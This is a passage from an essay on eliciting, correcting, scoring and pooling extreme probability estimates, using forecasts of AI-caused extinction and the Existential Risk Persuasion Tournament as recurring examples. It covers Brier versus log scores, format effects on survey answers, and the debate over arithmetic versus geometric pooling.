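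The researchers also tried ordinary least squares, which fits a straight line and is the closest method in their comparison to a linear correction. When they fitted the settings on the same benchmark, ordinary least squares scored 0.1119 and Platt scaling, which works on log-odds, scored 0.1071 (lower is better). With settings from a different set of questions, the scores were 0.1125 and 0.1104. Platt scaling scored better both times, though the second margin was small.

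The largest gains came from forecasts between 60% and 80%, followed by those between 20% and 40%. This pattern is weak evidence of where the correction is most accurate. If a slope of √3 were exactly right at every probability, the expected gain in Brier score would be the squared difference between the old and new forecasts. That gain peaks at 0.0145, for forecasts of about 76% and 24%. At 99% it is only 0.00009, although the correction changes the odds 29-fold, compared with 2.3-fold at 76%. At 0.01% it is about 0.00000001.

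By the same arithmetic, mistakes near 0% and 100% barely change the score. If 99% had been the correct probability, moving it to 99.97% would worsen the score by only 0.00009 per question. A formula can therefore improve the overall score while making the most extreme forecasts worse.

A slope that suits one forecaster also doesn't necessarily suit another. The slope of √3 improved AIA Forecaster's score by 5.6% but made the forecasts in Yuan and colleagues' tests 1.7% worse, although Bridgewater researchers worked on both systems. Murphy saw small gains from Platt scaling in preliminary tests on one language model but no clear overall gain on a newer one. Murphy also tried a formula that could pull combined forecasts towards 50%, but once fitted, it did not pull them at all. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a forum post, expresses wariness about extremizing in general, on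 the grounds that the size of the slope is one more number for the analyst to choose.

### How many cases a tail estimate needs

We can check an extreme estimate directly by collecting many claims with the same stated probability and counting the exceptions. The table shows how many claims we need, with no exceptions among them, to reject a given exception rate at the usual 5% threshold, assuming the outcomes are independent.

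| Exception rate to reject | Claims needed with no exceptions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A pessimist who wants to show that 99% is better than 90% needs 29 correct claims in a row at 99%, because someone who is right 90% of the time has only a 4.7% chance of such a run. Even a forecaster who is right 99% of the time would manage it only three times in four. An optimist who wants to reject 1% needs 299 claims in which the event never happens. That record would not establish 0.01%, since a forecaster whose events happen 0.3% of the time would achieve it about 40% of the time.

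Supporting a forecast of 0.01% takes about 30,000 claims at that probability, with none of the events occurring. If the events really happen once in 10,000 times, about three will occur on average, and the forecaster has a 95% chance of failing this test. A forecaster would pass reliably only if the events were rarer than stated.

Records of forecasts near 0% and 100% can show gross overconfidence fairly quickly, but they take a very long time to show that a forecaster's extreme probabilities are right. One miss in the first five claims at 99% is enough to reject that figure at the same threshold, and one occurrence in the first 500 claims at 0.01% is enough to reject 0.01%.

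Existing forecasting records are too short to verify a probability as small as 0.01%. Yuan and colleagues tested their method on 1,587 questions. If a forecaster had assigned 0.01% to every question and none of the events had happened, the result would have ruled out a true rate of 0.2% but not 0.1%.

A much larger collection of 888,328 forecasts of world politics does show that people's small probabilities carry information. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) rounded these forecasts into coarser categories, such as the seven verbal grades that US intelligence agencies use. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and this result did not depend on the extreme forecasts. In remarks on a US Holocaust Memorial Museum page, Friedman adds that precision helped most for very small probabilities, such as in distinguishing 5%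 from 2%.

That is a good reason not to impose a floor of 5%, but it doesn't help much with 0.01%, because the finest scale Friedman and colleagues consider is whole percentages. There are also fewer tests than forecasts, since a thousand forecasts of the same election share one outcome.

AI systems may solve part of this problem, because one could answer 30,000 questions about rare events, which no person is likely to do. The system would have to be free to give extreme answers, which Murphy's limits of 2% and 98% prevent. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The comparison extrapolates from forecasts that the superforecasters made in 2024.

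### The Brier and log penalties

The most common scoring rule, the Brier score, makes the problem worse because it barely penalizes errors near 0% and 100%. Stating the wrong probability adds the square of the error to the expected penalty, so stating 90% when the true probability is 99% adds 0.09², or 0.0081. Stating 1% when the true probability is 0.01% adds about 0.0001.

The log score uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Its expected penalty depends on which figure is right:

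| Right probability | Stated probability | Expected Brier penalty | Expected log penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 0.0081 | 0.144 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.0001 | 0.009 |

The Brier score penalizes the pessimist's possible error about 80 times as heavily as the optimist's. The log score penalizes it four times as heavily if both are overconfident and about eight times as heavily if both are too cautious. The optimist's error is larger in odds, but the log score still penalizes it less because the score averages over outcomes, and the outcome that would reveal that error is rare.

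Saying 0.01% when the right figure is 1% carries about the same Brier penalty, 0.0001, as saying 51% when the right figure is 50%. A forecaster could be wrong by a factor of a hundred about every rare event and make up for it by being slightly more accurate on close elections. A good Brier record is therefore almost no evidence that a forecaster can tell 0.01% from 1%. The log score distinguishes these errors much better, with a penalty about 180 times as large for the first as for the second.

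### Can a track record support an extinction estimate?

The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that nobody can use a track record to show that one person's estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI is better than another's. If someone with an excellent record of forecasting elections predicted that aliens would land within a year, that record would give us no reason to believe the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor think human extinction from AI is just as unlike the events on which forecasters have earned their reputations.

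Narayanan and Kapoor also imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with those probabilities spread evenly between 0% and 100%. One reports them exactly, while the other never reports less than 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the exact forecaster would need around a hundred million forecasts to have a 95% chance of the better log score, and around a trillion for the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

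That conclusion is too strong. The calculation assumes that the two forecasters answer different questions, so most of the difference in their scores is due to luck. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels, and I estimate that about 100,000 questions would be enough under either score. The forecasters disagree only on the roughly 1,000 of these with true probabilities below 1%, so an organiser who picked only such questions would need about 1,000.

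 For a forecaster who never goes below 0.01%, the number rises to about 100,000 rare events.

The objection about relevance still applies after this correction. A forecaster who judged a thousand questions about rare events in finance or chess well would have shown skill at those questions, but an estimate of the probability of human extinction from AI depends on whether anyone can build superintelligent AI and keep control of it.

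Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates of rare events upwards. They think it is rational to report the higher end of one's range, because the log score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who says 0% and is wrong. They acknowledge in a footnote that, more exactly, both scores reward reporting the mean. Someone who gives equal weight to 0.01% and 1% should say about 0.5%, which is half the higher figure and 50 times the lower one.

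A reader replied under the essay that uncertainty counts against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but if nobody can estimate that risk reliably, it is hard to see how they can be confident about what would raise it. Hickman (2024), who worked at the forecasting site Metaculus, replies in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that numerical forecasts let us track who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, so the disagreement is about whether success in forecasting milestones should make us trust someone's estimate of extinction risk.

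The best evidence on this comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts in 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes the results, including four on AI progress:

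| Outcome that occurred | Superforecasters | Subject experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics benchmark | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading benchmark | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four outcomes were independent, the chance of all four happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' estimates and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But fast progress in AI made all four more likely, so the superforecasters may have made one large mistake instead of four. Because they were wrong about AI progress, their record is a reason to distrust low estimates that depend on AI progressing slowly. It has less bearing on estimates that assume powerful AI will arrive and prove controllable.

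Even the Olympiad result doesn't show which correction to use. With the settings that take 99% to 90%, a linear correction would have raised the superforecasters' 2.3% to 11% and a slope correction to 14%, so both would have helped by about the same amount. The results of the two formulas differ much only at far smaller probabilities, such as 0.01%, where the tournament has no comparable result.

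The superforecasters were worse at forecasting AI progress, but overall they were about as accurate as the experts were in their own fields. Both groups had been too optimistic about climate technology, so neither consistently expected too little change. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a rule that predicted no change. This was partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen, and such a rule can do well on those questions without any information about risk.

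The tournament results so far offer little support for Hickman's proposal. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters did not lean towards high or low estimates, so their record cannot show which are closer to the truth.

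More of the questions will resolve in 2030. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. A "yes" would be nine times as likely under the experts' figure as under the superforecasters', but a "no" would be only 1.09 times as likely under the superforecasters' figure as under the experts', so it would be very weak evidence that the superforecasters were right.

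## How the answer format changes the estimate

Track records cannot yet show whose estimate of extinction risk is closest to the truth. A more basic problem is that the same people can give very different estimates when the form of the question changes. The XPT's organisers found this when they surveyed the public alongside the tournament, and the size of the effect surprised them. Measured in odds, it was far larger than the optimist's move from 0.01% to 1%.

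### The tournament and its medians

The XPT ran from June to October 2022. Williams, who summarised some of the results with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online teams of either superforecasters or experts. The organisers then merged each team of superforecasters with a team of experts for a second round of debate, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the tournament's forecasts as its "gold standard" for biological catastrophes.

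The organisers set aside money to reward accuracy on questions resolving by 2024 or 2030. Nobody can usefully promise a bonus for being right about 2100, so on the long-range questions they also paid people for predicting what the superforecasters and experts would say. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director explains that the headline figures are the participants' own beliefs, which earned them nothing. A participant who wrote 1% but would have settled on 0.01% after more thought therefore lost no money.

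For human extinction from any cause by 2100, the superforecasters' median was 1% and the experts' was 6%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians depend heavily on the date:

| AI extinction by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Gap in percentage points | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.02 | 200 |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% | 1.07 | 37 |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 2.62 | 8 |

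As the date gets later, the groups move apart in percentage points and closer together in odds.

The effect of the debate is just as ambiguous. On AI extinction by 2100, the experts started at 6% and the superforecasters at 0.5%. During the debate, the gap more than halved in percentage points, from 5.5 to 2.6, but shrank by less than a fifth in log-odds. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that someone who cares only about ratios should not see much convergence. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, also conclude that neither group moved the other much. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm their views because the outcome was unlikely to embarrass them.

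A later project brought together 22 people who disagreed more strongly, with one side putting the probability of catastrophe at 25% and the other at 0.1%. The sceptics said they would raise their estimate to 1% if an independent body concluded that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. That change would multiply their odds by about ten, but it would narrow the gap of roughly 25 percentage points between the groups by less than one point.

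### From 2% to 1 in 30 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, largely from the UK and the US, who answered in percentages. Their median estimates were 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fall between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Karger first thought that the institute might have learned as much by asking random people on the internet.

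The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, giving them a list of ten events and their probabilities. The list included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time, respondents filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Extinction by 2100 | Answer in percentages | Answer as 1 in X | Change in percentage points | Change in odds |
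|---|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 5 | 790,000-fold |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 2 | 610,000-fold |

In odds, the AI estimate drops by a factor about 6,000 times as large as the optimist's 101-fold concession, but in percentage points the drop is less than a quarter of the pessimist's 9-point move. Correcting 1 in 30 million back to 2% would need a slope of 0.23, a much stronger correction than the slope of about one half that reproduces the pessimist's and the optimist's moves.

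The graduates' median estimate for AI changed little as a share of their median for all causes, though, going from 40% in the first survey to 50% in the second. They seem to have had a fairly stable idea of how AI compares with other threats, but only a very loose idea of what probability to give it.

Suppose that the typical graduate now decides to be humbler, and uses the settings that take 99% to 90%:

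| Correction | 2% becomes | 1 in 30 million becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight 0.184 | 10.8% | 9.2% |
| Slope 0.478 | 13.5% | 1 in 3,800 |
| Shift, factor 11 | 18.3% | 1 in 2.7 million |

The linear correction nearly removes the effect of the format, but only because most of each result comes from the anchor. It multiplies the lower answer's odds by three million, a bigger change than the new format caused. The slope correction leaves the two answers a factor of 500 apart, and the shift keeps almost all of the difference.

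### Separating the odds from the examples

The follow-up changed both the units of the answer and the list of examples, and either change could explain the drop. People mostly see odds used for lotteries and other remote chances, and percentages used for elections and the weather. "0.1%" may therefore feel low and "1 in 1,000" high, although they are the same probability. The list of examples gives people tiny numbers to choose from, and they may infer that a tiny answer is expected. Some people may also have taken being asked a second time as a sign that their first answer was wrong.

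Some evidence suggests that the examples matter. When the institute repeated the exercise without the rarest events on the list, several respondents chose the lowest number left on it. Karger points out that they may have been badly calibrated, or may have been trying to say that the risk was very low. The graduates had also given a median of 0.001% for AI extinction by 2030 when answering in percentages, so asking for percentages does not stop people from giving small numbers.

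A better experiment would randomly assign new respondents to four groups. Two groups would answer in percentages and two as 1 in X. One group of each pair would see the ten examples, written in the same units as its answers (lightning would be about 0.0003%). Comparing the two groups without examples would isolate the effect of the units, and comparing groups that used the same units would isolate the effect of the examples. A fifth group could answer as 1 in X after seeing only fairly common events, such as a die landing on five. If its median stayed near 1 in 50, the rare examples would be the main cause of the drop.

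That design would show what changes people's answers, but not which answers are more accurate. Testing accuracy also requires questions with known answers. Karger asked Rodriguez one such question, the chance that a person in the US dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed the guess to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. Karger gave the right answer as about 1 in 50,000. The lightning figure made the estimate higher and more accurate, but one guess about a cause of death with good statistics doesn't establish that examples improve estimates of extinction risk.

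*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* includes finding and validating better ways to elicit low probabilities among the institute's plans for future tournaments. By September 2024, the institute had a large experiment on the subject under way, led by Pavel Atanasov, with forecasts from a few hundred people. Some ways of asking were producing more accurate answers than others, but Karger did not yet know whether those differences would persist.

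### Whether experts would move as far

An employee of the institute, giving a personal view, thought the format probably affected the tournament's participants less than it affected the public, because most of the experts already had considered opinions and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. The person who had raised the problem agreed but said nobody knew how much less. If the second format cut the superforecasters' estimates a thousandfold and the experts' ten-thousandfold, both groups would still have moved less than the public. But the superforecasters' 0.38% would become about 1 in 260,000 and the experts' 3% about 1 in 330,000, so the gap between them would almost disappear. When Karger spoke to Rodriguez, the institute had not yet tried the second format on either group.

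We can roughly check people's stated probabilities of extinction by 2100 against answers to other questions in the tournament. Williams reports each group's median estimate of the year in which humans will go extinct. If we assume the risk is the same every year from 2022, we can convert that year into a probability of extinction by 2100.

| Group | Median year of extinction | Implied chance by 2100 | Stated chance by 2100 |
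|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 2500 | 11% | 5% |
| Experts | 6261 | 1.3% | 6% |
| Superforecasters | 15,000 | 0.4% | 1% |

The assumption of constant risk is crude, since many people expect this century to be unusually dangerous. Even so, each group's two figures are within a factor of five of each other. Consistency between two formats is poor evidence that an estimate would hold up in a third, though. The public's two figures match most closely, yet the public then gave 1 in 15 million in a third format. At constant risk, that would put the median year of extinction about 800 million years away.

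The graduates also gave a median of 9 billion for the number of people still to be born. At the current rate of about 130 million births a year, 9 billion births would take about 70 years, so the median answer implies that extinction by 2100 is roughly as likely as not. Williams calls the figure too pessimistic even for people who expect extinction in 2500. Many respondents probably misunderstood the question or gave it little thought.

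Superforecasters can use very small numbers without prompting, as their median of 0.0001% for 2030 shows, but this does not show that they use them accurately. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), responding to criticism from Nassim Taleb and colleagues, say that the superforecasting programme needed questions that resolve quickly and never aimed to estimate the probabilities of extreme events.

The tournament's background material on AI risk also gave participants examples. It listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were exactly 5%. This may have kept the experts' answers close to 5%, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the superforecasters had the same list and gave a median of 0.38%.

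### Eleven orders of magnitude, and some zeros

The superforecasters also disagreed enormously, which their median doesn't show. In the individual answers the institute published, the highest probability of extinction caused by AI by 2100 is about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. On an ordinary percentage chart, half of the superforecasters' answers cluster near 0%. A logarithmic chart spreads out that cluster and shows that at least one in ten superforecasters answered below about 1 in 5 million. On the same chart, most of the AI experts' answers are spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty.

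Some people answer exactly 0%. They may think that AI cannot cause extinction, or they may have rounded down a very small probability. The median is the same either way, but the average of the log-odds is not, because a single true zero makes it infinite.

As with a credence of 100%, only the linear correction can move an exact zero. To use the slope or the shift, an analyst first has to replace the zero with some small number, which largely determines the result:

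| Number used in place of 0% | Linear, weight 0.184 | Slope 0.478 | Shift, factor 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.3% | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 1 in a million | 9.2% | 1 in 740 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 1 in a quadrillion | 9.2% | 1 in 15 million | 1 in 91 trillion |

Rounding causes a milder version of the same problem. If people round to whole percentages, an answer of 1% can stand for anything from 0.5% to 1.5%, a threefold range in odds, whereas the odds vary by only 4% across the range that rounds to 50%. All three corrections turn exactly 1% into 10%, but they give different ranges for probabilities from 0.5% to 1.5%. The linear correction gives 9.6% to 10.4%, the slope gives 7.4% to 11.9%, and the shift gives 5.2% to 14.3%. Rounding also hides differences at the top of the scale, where 99.9% and 99.99% would both become 100%.

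Careless answers near 0% do little damage on the linear scale, which is a real advantage. But the linear correction achieves this by ignoring the difference between a careless answer of zero and a carefully argued answer of one in a billion.

Some questionnaires make rounding more likely. A 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers for the probabilities of several outcomes of advanced AI, and the answers had to add up to 100%. A researcher who thought the worst outcome had a one-in-a-million chance would have had to enter 0.0001% and divide the remaining 99.9999% among the others, which is much harder than entering 0% or 1%.

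### A belief or a habit

Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan wanted to be optimistic and, in Karger's paraphrase, answered, "Not zero. Maybe like 15%." That is 40 times the superforecasters' median. Khan may have meant 15% literally, but she could also have been saying "probably not" in an interview where she was expected to give a percentage.

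Before moderating an estimate of 0.01% or 2%, it is worth finding out whether the person would give a similar answer in another form. One way is to compare the estimate with a familiar risk. Someone who means 2% literally thinks that human extinction from AI this century is 6,000 times as likely as a given person's eventual death by lightning, and someone who means 0.01% thinks it is 30 times as likely. Another way is to ask for the order of magnitude first, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, then narrow it. Neither method is neutral, because the lightning figure may lower the answer and the choice of ranges may suggest an answer.

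If a person's answers in different formats stay within a factor of two or three of each other, they probably reflect a belief, and it makes sense to ask whether that belief is too extreme. If the answers differ by a factor of a thousand, the uncertainty about what the person believes is larger than an 11-fold or even a 101-fold correction.

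## Combining estimates that differ by orders of magnitude

People who ask the pessimist and the optimist to be humbler often mean that each should give some weight to the other's view. The obvious way to do that is to average the two estimates. Two common methods are *arithmetic pooling*, which averages the probabilities, and *geometric pooling*, which averages the log-odds. Averaging the log-odds gives the geometric mean of the odds, which for two equally weighted estimates is the square root of the product of their odds.

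If the pessimist's 99% and the optimist's 0.01% get equal weight, arithmetic pooling gives 49.5%. Geometric pooling multiplies their odds, 99 and 1/9,999, to get 0.0099, then takes the square root. The result is odds of 0.0995, or a probability of about 9%. Each rule moves both estimates the same distance on its own scale. Arithmetic pooling moves each by 49.5 percentage points. Geometric pooling changes each person's odds by a factor of 995, which lowers the pessimist's probability by 90 points and raises the optimist's by 9.

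Few people would give an opponent half of the weight. With a weight of 10%, the results are:

| Who is averaging | Own estimate | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimist, giving the optimist 10% | 99% | 89.1% | 96.1% |
| Optimist, giving the pessimist 10% | 0.01% | 9.9% | 0.04% |

Arithmetic and geometric pooling are the linear and slope corrections, respectively, with the other person's estimate as the anchor. We can also calculate how much weight someone gave the other person's estimate from how far they moved. A pessimist who moves to 90% has given the optimist's estimate 9% of the weight under arithmetic pooling and 17% under geometric pooling. An optimist who moves to 1% has given the pessimist's estimate 1% of the weight under arithmetic pooling and 33% under geometric pooling. So the pessimist has deferred more than the optimist under arithmetic pooling but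 less under geometric pooling.

### The case for averaging log-odds

The forecasting researcher Jaime Sevilla recommends geometric pooling as the default, mainly because it has been more accurate. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a formula that averages the log-odds and then extremizes the result. The formula beat several widely used methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 experts. Sevilla reports that geometric pooling beat both the arithmetic mean and the median on these data even without extremizing. His earlier post *Aggregating forecasts* gives best extremizing factors ranging from 1.16 to 3.92, so it would be hard to choose one in advance.

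A reader of Sevilla's work then compared the rules on 847 resolved questions from Metaculus. With more weight on recent forecasts, geometric pooling had a Brier score of 0.116 and arithmetic pooling 0.122. With equal weights, the scores were 0.130 and 0.138. Geometric pooling scored better (lower) both times, but the weights mattered more than the rule, since arithmetic pooling with more weight on recent forecasts beat geometric pooling with equal weights.

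These results provide little evidence about an estimate of 0.01%, because the Metaculus comparison used only forecasts from 1% to 99%. Sevilla's simulations suggest that when individual forecasts lie between 10% and 90%, the two pools usually differ by less than 3 percentage points.

Alex Mennen, who argues for arithmetic pooling, points out that geometric pooling tends to give more extreme answers, and that the forecasters in these data were underconfident as a group. This could also explain the better scores, since any rule that pushed the forecasters' average outwards would have done well. Sevilla tested this on Metaculus by letting each rule extremize by the factor that suited it best. The two rules then had the same Brier score, and geometric pooling was ahead only on the log score. I think this leaves the accuracy argument for geometric pooling fairly weak.

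Sevilla's second argument is that arithmetic pooling largely ignores the information in extreme forecasts. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance, and an insider with private information gives it 1 in 1,000. Arithmetic pooling gives about 5%. If the insider had said 1 in 10,000, the result would still be about 5%, although the insider would be claiming much stronger evidence. Geometric pooling gives 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

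The third argument is that geometric pooling has a property called *external Bayesianity*. When everyone agrees on the strength of some new evidence, it makes no difference whether they update first and then pool, or pool first and then update. Suppose the pessimist and the optimist both learn something that favours catastrophe by 10 to 1. The geometric pool rises from 9% to 49.9% in either order. With arithmetic pooling, the order matters enormously:

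| Order | Arithmetic pool | Geometric pool |
|---|---|---|
| Pool, then update | 90.7% | 49.9% |
| Update, then pool | 50.0% | 49.9% |

Mennen considers this property a fault. The pessimist expected evidence of catastrophe and the optimist did not, so seeing it should make the pessimist more credible. In the example, the pessimist gave the evidence 9.9 times the probability that the optimist did. If we increase the ratio of the pessimist's weight to the optimist's by the same factor, the pessimist's weight rises from 50% to 91%, and updating before pooling also gives 90.7%. Arithmetic pooling therefore handles evidence correctly if we update the weights too. Geometric pooling gives the same answer in either order with fixed weights, but it ignores what the evidence shows about who was right.

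### The case for averaging probabilities

Mennen's main objection, in *Average probabilities, not log odds*, is that geometric pooling can produce probabilities that do not sum to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three events, A, B and C, must happen. Each of three experts gives a different event 50% and the other two 25% each. For event A, the odds are 1, 1/3 and 1/3, and their geometric mean is about 0.48, which is a probability of about 32.5%. By symmetry, B and C get the same probability, so the total is about 97%. Arithmetic pooling gives each event one third.

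The gap is small here because the experts nearly agree. If each expert instead gave a different event 98% and the other two events 1% each, geometric pooling would give every event 14.6%, and the total would be 44%.

One reader replied that anyone who knows exactly one event must happen can rescale the three figures to add to 100%. Mennen answered that the probability of A would then depend on which other questions people had asked. It would be 32.5% if the experts discussed only A, and 33.3% if they also discussed B and C. Someone who could foresee that rise should have given A the higher figure from the start. For the three confident experts, the same change would raise A from 14.6% to 33.3%.

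The second objection starts from a case with a clear answer, in which one source is right, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which source is right. The overall probability is then the average of the sources' probabilities, weighted by each source's chance of being right. The formula for a flawed argument averages two probabilities for the same reason. An observer who gives the pessimist's and the optimist's models each a 50% chance of being the right one should say 49.5%.

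Mennen also argues that probabilities are the right scale for decisions. Suppose one expert says 1% and another says 0.01%. The arithmetic pool is 0.5% and the geometric pool is 0.1%. If the first expert had said 3%, the arithmetic pool would nearly triple, while the geometric pool would rise by about three quarters. If the second expert had instead said one in a billion, the arithmetic pool would hardly change, but the geometric pool would fall about 300-fold. Mennen thinks that someone acting on the answer should care much more about the difference between 1% and 3% than about the difference between 0.01% and one in a billion, since the first expert may have good reasons for the higher figure.

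One unreliable source among many can move an average of probabilities only a little, but it can move an average of log-odds without limit. If nine people say 99% and a tenth says one in a trillion, geometric pooling, which averages the log-odds, gives about 80%, and the result keeps falling as the tenth estimate gets smaller. Arithmetic pooling, which averages the probabilities, gives 89.1% however small the tenth estimate is.

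Sevilla replies that arithmetic pooling gives too much influence to anyone with a high estimate. If nine people say 0.01% and the tenth says 99%, the arithmetic pool is 9.9% and the geometric pool is 0.04%. The arithmetic pool would still be 9.9% if the nine lowered their estimates to zero.

How much evidence an estimate implies depends on its distance from the starting probability, so the person with the more extreme number does not necessarily know more. Mennen gives the example of two experts who forecast the exact sequence of the next twenty flips of a coin. One gives every sequence the same chance, about one in a million, while the other gives one particular sequence a 10% chance. Although 10% is the less extreme figure, the second expert is claiming remarkable knowledge about the coin, because the starting probability is about one in a million.

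### Examples that favour each rule

A commenter on Mennen's post offered a lottery as a counterexample to arithmetic pooling. Nine people say that a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and a tenth person says 1 in 10. Arithmetic pooling gives about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a very good investment. Geometric pooling gives about 1 in 20 million, which is still too high but far more sensible.

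Another commenter gave an example with the same numbers but the opposite conclusion. Ten people estimate the probability that you will catch a virus containing a particular genetic sequence within the next year. Nine base their estimate on the length of the sequence and say 1 in 100 million. The tenth looks it up in a database, finds that every known variant of the virus behind COVID-19 contains it, and says 1 in 10. Here the tenth person deserves nearly all of the weight, and the geometric pool is badly wrong. No formula that uses only the ten estimates can distinguish this case from the lottery, because the estimates are the same in both.

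A third commenter simulated a situation that favours averaging log-odds. The probability of an event starts at 50% and moves at random as news arrives, until the event either happens or doesn't. Each expert reports the probability at one random moment, but nobody knows which expert looked last. The latest report reflects all the news behind the earlier ones, so it would be best to copy it. Later reports tend to be more extreme, which favours averaging log-odds because it gives extreme reports more influence. It beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and by a larger margin when the news was more volatile. Mennen at first thought that the simulated experts were overconfident, but withdrew the objection after the model was explained. The commenter who built the model said that a toy example can make any pooling method look good, and that finding the best one requires data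 from the relevant field.

Random error gives another argument for averaging log-odds. Suppose the right probability is 0.01%, and many forecasters report it with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 3 in log-odds. The average of their log-odds converges on the right answer, while the average of their probabilities converges on 0.47%, as calculated earlier for errors of this size. When a commenter proposed a similar model, Mennen objected that it fails for a single forecaster, whose report must be corrected for noise before use. The commenter conceded this but noted that the argument still holds for a large crowd.

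Both rules sometimes fail. The philosopher Toby Ord imagines dealing a jack, a queen and a king to three players, one card each, where the player with the king wins. The first two players look at their own cards, and each privately reports a 50% chance that the third player will win. Together, the reports show that neither of the first two players holds the king, so the true probability is 100%, but any average of the reports is 50%.

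Sevilla has since accepted one exception to the default, which is to average the probabilities when the estimates come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions. Sevilla still recommends geometric pooling for estimates from people who have already weighed everything they know. Much of the gap between 99% and 0.01% on AI seems to come from mutually exclusive assumptions about, for example, whether very capable systems will have goals of their own. To that extent, an observer who can't tell which assumption is true should average the probabilities. The case for geometric pooling is much stronger when two people share their assumptions and differ only in how they judge the same evidence.

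### The link to scoring rules

Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, prove that each way of scoring forecasts has a matching way of pooling them. The match is arithmetic pooling for the Brier score and geometric pooling for the log score.

The match comes from how much a forecaster has at stake on the outcome, meaning the score if the event happens minus the score if it doesn't. Under the log score, the difference for a forecast of p is

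ln p − ln(1 − p)

which is the log-odds. In the version of the Brier score that Neyman and Roughgarden use, where higher is better, the difference is 4p − 2. For example, a forecast of 70% earns 0.82 if the event happens and 0.02 if it doesn't, a difference of 0.8. The matching pool is the forecast whose difference equals the average of the experts' differences. For the log score, that means averaging log-odds. For the Brier score, it means averaging 4p − 2, which is the same as averaging p.

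Suppose someone who knows nothing about AI has to give one forecast, and could simply pick the pessimist's or the optimist's at random. The matching pool also has the largest guaranteed improvement over that random pick, whatever happens. The table shows how much each forecast reduces the expected penalty under the ordinary Brier score for a yes-or-no question.

| Scoring rule and forecast | Improvement if catastrophe happens | Improvement if it does not |
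|---|---|---|
| Brier, 49.5% | 0.245 | 0.245 |
| Log, 9.05% | 2.21 | 2.21 |
| Log, 49.5% | 3.91 | 1.62 |

Under the log score, a forecast of 49.5% does better than the geometric pool if catastrophe happens, but its guaranteed improvement is only 1.62, compared with the pool's 2.21.

The theorem shows that the pooling dispute and the choice of score involve the same judgement about how much the difference between two very small probabilities matters. It does not show that either pool is accurate, because its guarantee compares the pool only with choosing an expert at random, and both experts may be badly wrong. Neyman has commented that people who see no important difference between 0.01% and 1% might as well average probabilities. He does not advise automatically matching the pool to the score, because geometric pooling did better on Metaculus even when judged by the Brier score.

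Neyman and Roughgarden also show how to learn the experts' weights from questions that have already been resolved. If the scoring rule caps the penalty, as the Brier score does, a simple updating method does nearly as well in the long run as the best fixed weights. The method needs many resolved questions, so nobody can use it directly to weight opinions about extinction.

### An estimate of 1.6% and an estimate of 9.7%

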